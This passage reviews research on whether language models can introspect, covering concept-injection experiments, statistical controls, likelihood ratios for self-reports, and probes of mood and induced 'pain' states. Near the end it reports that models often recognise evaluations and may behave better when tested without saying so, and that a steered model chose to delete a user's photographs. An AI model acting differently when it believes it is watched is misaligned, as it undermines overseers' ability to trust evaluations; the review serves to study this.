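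Some false signals survive any correction for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to social emotions in a dead fish. The paper analysed a language model with random weights and found many components whose activity correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. A standard correction would remove those correlations. But a probe could also predict the sentiment from the random network's activations with some success, presumably because the activations still carried information about the words. The paper therefore recommends also running the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the network.

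### Eleven features that track detection without causing it

In a follow-up study, ostegm looked for features associated with detecting injections in Gemma 3 4B. A sparse autoencoder divided the activations at layer 22 into 262,144 features. Testing that many features at the 5% significance level would produce about 13,000 false positives, so ostegm required a large effect. Eleven features were much more active when the model detected an injection than when it missed one. Their labels suggested self-monitoring, emotional language and hedging.

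ostegm then intervened on all eleven. Zeroing them during an injection left detection at 75.0%, compared with 70.0% normally (p = 0.66). Activating them without an injection lowered the rate of false reports from 48.9% to 35.0% (p = 0.024), although features that cause detection should have raised it. ostegm concludes that the features accompany detection but don't cause it.

Another possible explanation for the first result is self-repair, also called the hydra effect, in which other components compensate for one that researchers have removed. Suppose the eleven features add 2 to the log-odds of a report, and a backup adds 2 only when they are inactive. Zeroing the eleven features would then leave the log-odds unchanged, even though the model normally relies on them. One could check this by looking for features that become more active after the ablation and zeroing those too. Self-repair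 is a weaker explanation for the second result, because that test removed nothing.

The computation may also involve far more than eleven features. In Gemma3-27B, it took 4,500 features to explain 62% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Mao and colleagues found that zeroing 100 Write features instead of 10 raised the causal gap in Qwen-3 8B from 0.224 to 0.358. The gap barely changed in the 4B model, where fewer features account for most of the effect.

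The choice of trials may be the biggest weakness. Gemma 3 4B generated claims of noticing something in almost half of the uninjected trials, so it would probably have produced many of its "detections" without an injection. Features that separate detections from misses may therefore reflect how the model writes such claims. Comparing correct reports with false ones would have isolated detection better. The ablation test was also small, with 80 trials, so a true drop of up to about 9 percentage points would be compatible with the result.

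### A null result from too weak an injection

bamdad's size series replaced an earlier one in which the injections were too weak. In that first run, no model named a concept in any of its 216 trials. This included the 32B Coder, in which earlier work had found an effect. Everything else looked normal. There were no false reports without an injection or with a random vector, and the grader correctly recognised an ideal report.

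The injections were roughly 4 to 18 times weaker than in the work bamdad was trying to reproduce. bamdad had taken the strength from a steering study that aimed for coherent text. None of the controls could have revealed how weak the injections were, because they give the same results whether a model can't detect injections or receives almost no injection.

bamdad found the problem by measuring the KL divergence, which is zero when an intervention leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. It was 0.012 for the concept vectors and 0.009 for random ones. For a choice between two equally likely words, these values correspond to shifts from 50% to about 58% and 57%, so the concept vectors did little more than the random ones.

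The grading had also failed. The grading service ran out of credit partway through, so some replies counted as misses. For the second run, bamdad used a grader that stops with an error when credit runs out. bamdad also set the new strength in advance, at twice the length of the original concept vector, because trying different strengths until one worked would have brought back the multiple-comparisons problem.

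### The order in which to apply the controls

A sceptic should first run the checks that show whether the other results mean anything, then test the simplest explanations for a positive result. Steps 3 to 6 are for experiments in which a model reports on an injection, while the other steps also apply to experiments on planning, rhyming and memory.

1. Measure how much the intervention changes the next-token probabilities, and try the procedure on a model that is known to show the effect. This excludes null results caused by a weak injection or a broken grader.
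2. Read the log-odds as well as the answers, and count refusals and incoherent replies separately. This excludes thresholds that come from the scoring rule.
3. Repeat the test without an injection. This excludes a model that always claims to detect one.
4. Inject the same vectors while asking unrelated questions with the same starting log-odds. This excludes yes-bias and a general loss of confidence.
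5. Inject random vectors that change the output as much as the concept vectors do. This excludes a reaction to disturbance of any kind.
6. Change the text instead of the activations. This excludes a model that reports anything unusual. Llama-3.1-8B does poorly here. Singh and colleagues found that it claimed an internal change in 35.8% of injected trials and in 32.9% of trials where they had changed only the text.
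7. Select probes and components on one set of prompts, test them on a different kind, and run the same analysis on a randomised network. This excludes chance findings and information that any network would carry.
8. Ablate the selected components together with likely backups, activate them where the signal is normally absent, and repeat both tests on an unrelated task. This excludes by-products of the behaviour and components that affect every task.

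## How far a model's self-report can be trusted when its internals disagree

The controls described above test whether a model's reports depend on an injection at all. Someone who has just read a single answer needs to know how far it should change their mind. Bayes' rule answers this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the model gives that answer with an injection and without one:

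odds of an injection after the answer = odds before × likelihood ratio

ratio for "yes" = P(yes | injection) / P(yes | no injection)

ratio for "no" = P(no | injection) / P(no | no injection)

A ratio of 1 means the answer is no evidence either way. The table starts from even odds and applies the ratio to two of the models that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested. The document is the one arguing that models can introspect.

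| Model and prompt | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without | Ratio for "yes" | Ratio for "no" | P(injection) after "yes" | P(injection) after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, default | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5 | 0.999 | 60% | 49.97% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 50 | 0.61 | 98% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, document | 73% | 97% | 0.75 | 9 | 43% | 90% |

By default, the Qwen model answers "no" almost every time, whether or not there was an injection, so a "no" provides almost no evidence. With the document, its "yes" is strong evidence of an injection, but its "no" is still weak evidence because the model misses 60% of injections. In Llama, the same document reverses what the answers indicate, so a "no" becomes good evidence of an injection.

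Even with a ratio of 50, a "yes" can be more likely false than true. If one conversation in a hundred contained an injection, a "yes" from the Qwen model would raise the probability of an injection from 1% to about 34%. The ratios apply only to the model, prompt and kind of injection that the researchers measured.

### Denials that training produces

A model may deny a change because training has made denial its usual answer to such questions. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) reports an extreme case. Ferrara used a "pain direction" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found by comparing sentences about pain with matched sentences about fear, sadness and other states. He added this direction and several others to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while each model did a neutral task, then asked what had changed. In all 17,640 reports, including those from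 unaltered runs, Qwen2.5-32B said that nothing had changed. It was therefore equally likely to deny a change whether or not there had been one, which gives its denial a ratio of exactly 1.

Removing a trained denial can replace one fixed answer with another instead of uncovering an informative one. Tagliabue and colleagues released an adapter, a small set of extra weights, trained to stop the models from denying that they have feelings. With this adapter and one wording of the question, Qwen2.5-7B chose "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials in every condition, with or without an alteration. The unmodified model never chose it under that wording.

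Macar and colleagues had more success when they removed the direction behind refusals from Gemma3-27B. For weak injections, the ratio for "no" fell from 0.89 to 0.39, which made a denial much more informative. But the model also began to make some false reports, so the ratio for "yes" was about 9 after the removal. Gemma's denials had partly hidden a usable signal, but the adapter in Ferrara's experiment revealed nothing comparable.

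### A signal does not make a "yes" true

Suppose that a probe finds a signal for some state in a model's activations, and the model also reports that state. The report seems to confirm the probe. But if the report depends only on the signal, then

P(yes | signal, state present) = P(yes | signal, state absent)

and the ratio for "yes" is 1 once we know about the signal. The report adds nothing, and if the signal also responds to something else, both will be wrong together.

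Singh and colleagues used text to push models towards a concept. Gemma3-27B reported an injection in none of the ordinary trials, 10.9% of the trials with a real injection and 48.5% of the trials with text that pushed it towards the concept. A "yes" therefore seems to be excellent evidence of an injection if the only alternative is an ordinary prompt. If the alternative is that someone manipulated the prompt, the likelihood ratio is 0.22 (10.9% divided by 48.5%), so a "yes" favours manipulation over injection.

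This version of the test gave the model no way to report a manipulated prompt, so Singh and colleagues also ran a version with three possible answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B with one of their two prompts.

| What the researchers did | Model answers "nothing" | Model answers "injection" | Model answers "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
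| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

They count this as a failure because the model attributed real injections to the two causes about equally often. That is fair, but the answers were still slightly informative. When the model reported any change, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a manipulated prompt. With the other prompt, its answers were close to chance.

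Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that text also changes a model's hidden states. A model that confuses the two conditions may have access to the change and be wrong only about its cause. But anyone relying on the report often needs to know the cause.

### Labels that a model can predict from the text

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a method they call biofeedback, after the technique of showing people live readings of their own heart rate or brain activity. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had trained a probe on a model's activations to separate descriptions of wrong and acceptable behaviour. They labelled sentences according to the probe's scores, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label a new sentence. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

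A simpler explanation is that the model judged the sentences themselves. A probe for wrongdoing will usually label a sentence by whether it describes wrongdoing, so the model can learn the rule from the text alone. To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The new labels still came from the model's activations but no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell close to that of always choosing the more common label.

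The shuffled test may be too strict, because a probe trained on random labels finds an arbitrary direction that the model probably doesn't use in its normal computation. A model that fails to report such a direction may still be able to monitor the states it does use.

Another of their controls avoids this problem. Ji-An and colleagues also made labels from the main directions along which the activations vary. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. It usually did as well as the model or better. They got the same result on a task from a related study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly their own activations favoured one of two conflicting facts, such as Paris or Rome as the capital of France. Gemma3-27B predicted the strength of the true fact correctly 48%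 of the time, while a classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as France and Rome, scored 57%. The original results therefore don't show that the models used anything beyond the input.

### Leakage, access and the limits of behaviour

Singh and colleagues would not count a model as introspecting just because it solved a task that no outsider could solve from the text. Every answer a language model gives depends on its hidden states. A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its own representation of the review, but nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the word for a second-order process, which takes a representation of another of the model's computations as its input. Such a process should have partly separate circuits and fail in a different way. A first-order failure makes the answer wrong, whereas a second-order failure makes the model's confidence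 wrong, even though the answer may be right.

Singh and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone cannot establish introspection in this sense. They regard the circuit that Macar and colleagues found as a step towards the necessary evidence, but think a first-order anomaly detector would also explain it.

Ferrara framed this distinction as one between second-order access and first-order leakage, where the changed state directly influences the report. He adds a third possibility, that an alteration still active when the question arrives can change how the model encodes the question, so that the model answers a slightly different one. Removing the alteration before the question, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, rules this out.

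To estimate how much of a model's success is leakage, Ferrara proposes measuring detection at many strengths and extrapolating to the point where the alteration no longer affects the model's next-token predictions:

leakage share = 1 − m₀ / m

Here m is the average excess of "yes" answers in altered runs over unaltered ones, and m₀ is the excess that remains at that point. If m were 20 percentage points and m₀ were 5, leakage would account for 75% of the effect. Ferrara found no excess to divide, so the method is still unproven. It also has a gap, because an alteration might leave the predictions on a task unchanged and still push the answer to the question towards "yes". He accepts that behavioural tests can limit the role of leakage but cannot fully separate it from access.

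Others reply that detecting an internal anomaly is already a limited form of introspection. Lederman and Mahowald take this view and compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) influential account of human introspection. They read it as saying that people can sense that something has happened in their minds and then invent an explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use a definition that requires only that the state cause the report and that an outsider be unable to get the same information without special access. Zou and colleagues likewise treat their task as a test of limited introspection, because the text is the same in every condition and only the hidden states differ.

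Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues accept that weaker notions of self-knowledge exist and say their criticism targets the stronger one. A report can also be useful without second-order access, just as a smoke alarm is good evidence of fire even though it doesn't represent itself. But the mechanism behind a report determines how far a measured ratio carries over to new cases. If a model is only detecting anomalies, its success with injected concepts is no reason to trust its reports about its motives or plans, which may not be anomalous.

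### Right that something happened, wrong about what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. The ranges below span the different injection layers and include only coherent replies.

| Model | Reports an injection | Names the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
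| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Because so few trials had no injection, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. At the best layer, the data therefore support a ratio for "yes" of at least 5 or 6 in each model, which makes a "yes" useful but far from conclusive. At the worst layers, the data don't establish that a "yes" is evidence of an injection at all.

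When Qwen named a wrong concept, the word was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%, and "dog" was among the top three in both models. Neither word was on the list of injected concepts. "Apple" seems to be a typical word for Qwen, which gave it a probability of 97% when asked simply to name a word. Llama almost never answered "apple" to that request, so its preference remains unexplained. Even without the "apple" answers, Qwen's wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

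Three further experiments suggest that the models detect an injection first and find a name for it later:

- Lederman and Mahowald put the injected word into the model's earlier reply. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers.
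- They measured when each name appeared. Wrong names came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

They conclude that the models can detect that something happened but can't identify what, and that when a model names the topic correctly, this is because the vector is still pushing it towards that topic.

A report of content therefore needs its own likelihood ratio:

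ratio for a name = P(model gives this name | this concept injected) / P(model gives this name | another concept injected)

If a model answered "apple" in 30% of trials whichever concept was injected, the ratio for "apple" would be 1. If it answered "volcano" in 10% of volcano injections and 0.1% of others, the ratio for "volcano" would be 100. (These numbers are invented.) So an unusual name can be good evidence even from a model that is usually wrong. But these experiments provide no support for details the model may add, such as how the thought arose or what it was like.

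### Answers about language and ratings of mood

Models might do better when asked about subjects closer to their ordinary work than injected concepts. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025), which Lederman and Mahowald cite, tested this for grammar and word prediction. A model's knowledge of a sentence shows in the probabilities it assigns to the words. If the model can inspect that knowledge, its answers to questions about the sentence should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The study found no such advantage. The models often answered correctly, but they could have done so from knowledge of the language, without any knowledge of themselves.

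In later work, Song and colleagues proposed a general standard under which a report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same amount of computation or less.

Numerical ratings might reveal a state that a yes/no answer hides, as the stated confidence of one of Ferrara's models seemed to do. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested mood ratings in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for four states, which they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Each model then held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to rate one of its states from 0 to 9.

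The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Over the ten turns, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus went up while the probe scores went down. Even in the combinations of model and state where the two had a clear positive relationship, the probe score from before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. A probe score taken after the question, at the start of the answer, explained 13.6% in the corresponding combinations.

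Asking a question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question that didn't mention feelings, about the length of the previous reply, moved it just as far. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking disturbs the state that the rating is supposed to measure. They also acknowledge that, after a question, the probe could be picking up the rating the model is about to give.

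The models' self-ratings depend on their activations. When the researchers steered a model along a probe's direction, its rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to the probe for the state being rated than to any of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations. A model's ratings of itself were also almost as closely related to its ratings of the user as to its ratings of "the assistant". Larger models were no better at reporting the specific state they were asked about.

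### Larger models and unstated test awareness

Lederman and Mahowald's results show that the gap between signal and report persists in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Claude Opus 4.1 missed about four in five injections even under Lindsey's best settings. Martorell and Bianchi also cite Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic compared the models' ratings of their own sentiment with emotion probes and found at most moderate correlations, even though it took the probe readings after the question, where agreement should be easiest to find.

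This gap matters in safety testing because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. According to studies that Martorell and Bianchi cite, models often recognise tests, and researchers can read this recognition from the activations and steer it. An evaluator who looks only for written remarks such as "this may be a test" could miss it. Suppose a model mentions a test in 10% of the cases where its activations represent one, and never otherwise. Its silence is then 0.9 times as likely when the activations represent a test as when they don't, so it is barely any evidence that the model took the situation to be real.

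Researchers have proposed steering a model away from recognising that it is being tested, so that it behaves as it would in ordinary use. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that a model able to detect the steering may take it as a sign that something is unusual. Their results show that a model can carry such a signal while denying it.

### Reports about feelings

Ferrara tested whether a model's reports reveal an emotional state that an experimenter has induced. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with the pain direction, across versions with and without the adapter. Yet the direction affected its behaviour. When the model could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it chose deletion about four times in five with the pain direction, but less than a third of the time with the sadness direction.

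Linear probes separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy across the models. These probes are better evidence than those in Ferrara's earlier study because they read a token he had not altered, so attention must have carried the information there. He also trained models to report the condition, and they did so without error on new tasks. But they correctly named at most 6% of directions they had not seen in training, so they had learned to recognise particular directions, not to report their states in general.

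The vector was no longer active during most of these reports. When Ferrara kept it active during both the question and the answer, at about the strength used in the original work, the models still named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else. The vector had shifted the model's judgements about emotion in general, so even frequent reports of pain would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

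An unaltered model that read the altered models' answers often recognised the emotion better than the altered models themselves did. At the higher strength, it identified pain in 15% to 79% of the answers, depending on which model wrote them. For this kind of state, reading what a model writes about other things can be more informative than asking it how it feels.

None of this establishes that the silent models were in pain. The direction comes from sentences that describe pain, and when Ferrara steered Llama along it, the model wrote self-critical text with no words for physical pain. The direction partly distinguishes whose pain a sentence describes, since it responds about twice as strongly to first-person descriptions as to third-person ones. But in the late layers, it responds more to threats against other people than to threats against the model.

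To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers also need cases in which they know whether the state is present. They have such cases for an injected vector, because they put it there, but not for feelings. These experiments can therefore measure how well reports such as "I am in pain" and "I feel nothing" track a particular direction in the model's activations, but not how well they track feelings or their absence.

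Whether any of the reports involve second-order access could still matter. Lederman and Mahowald mention the higher-order thought theory of consciousness, under which introspective access to a state may be enough to make it conscious. They take no position on whether detecting an injection is the right kind of access.
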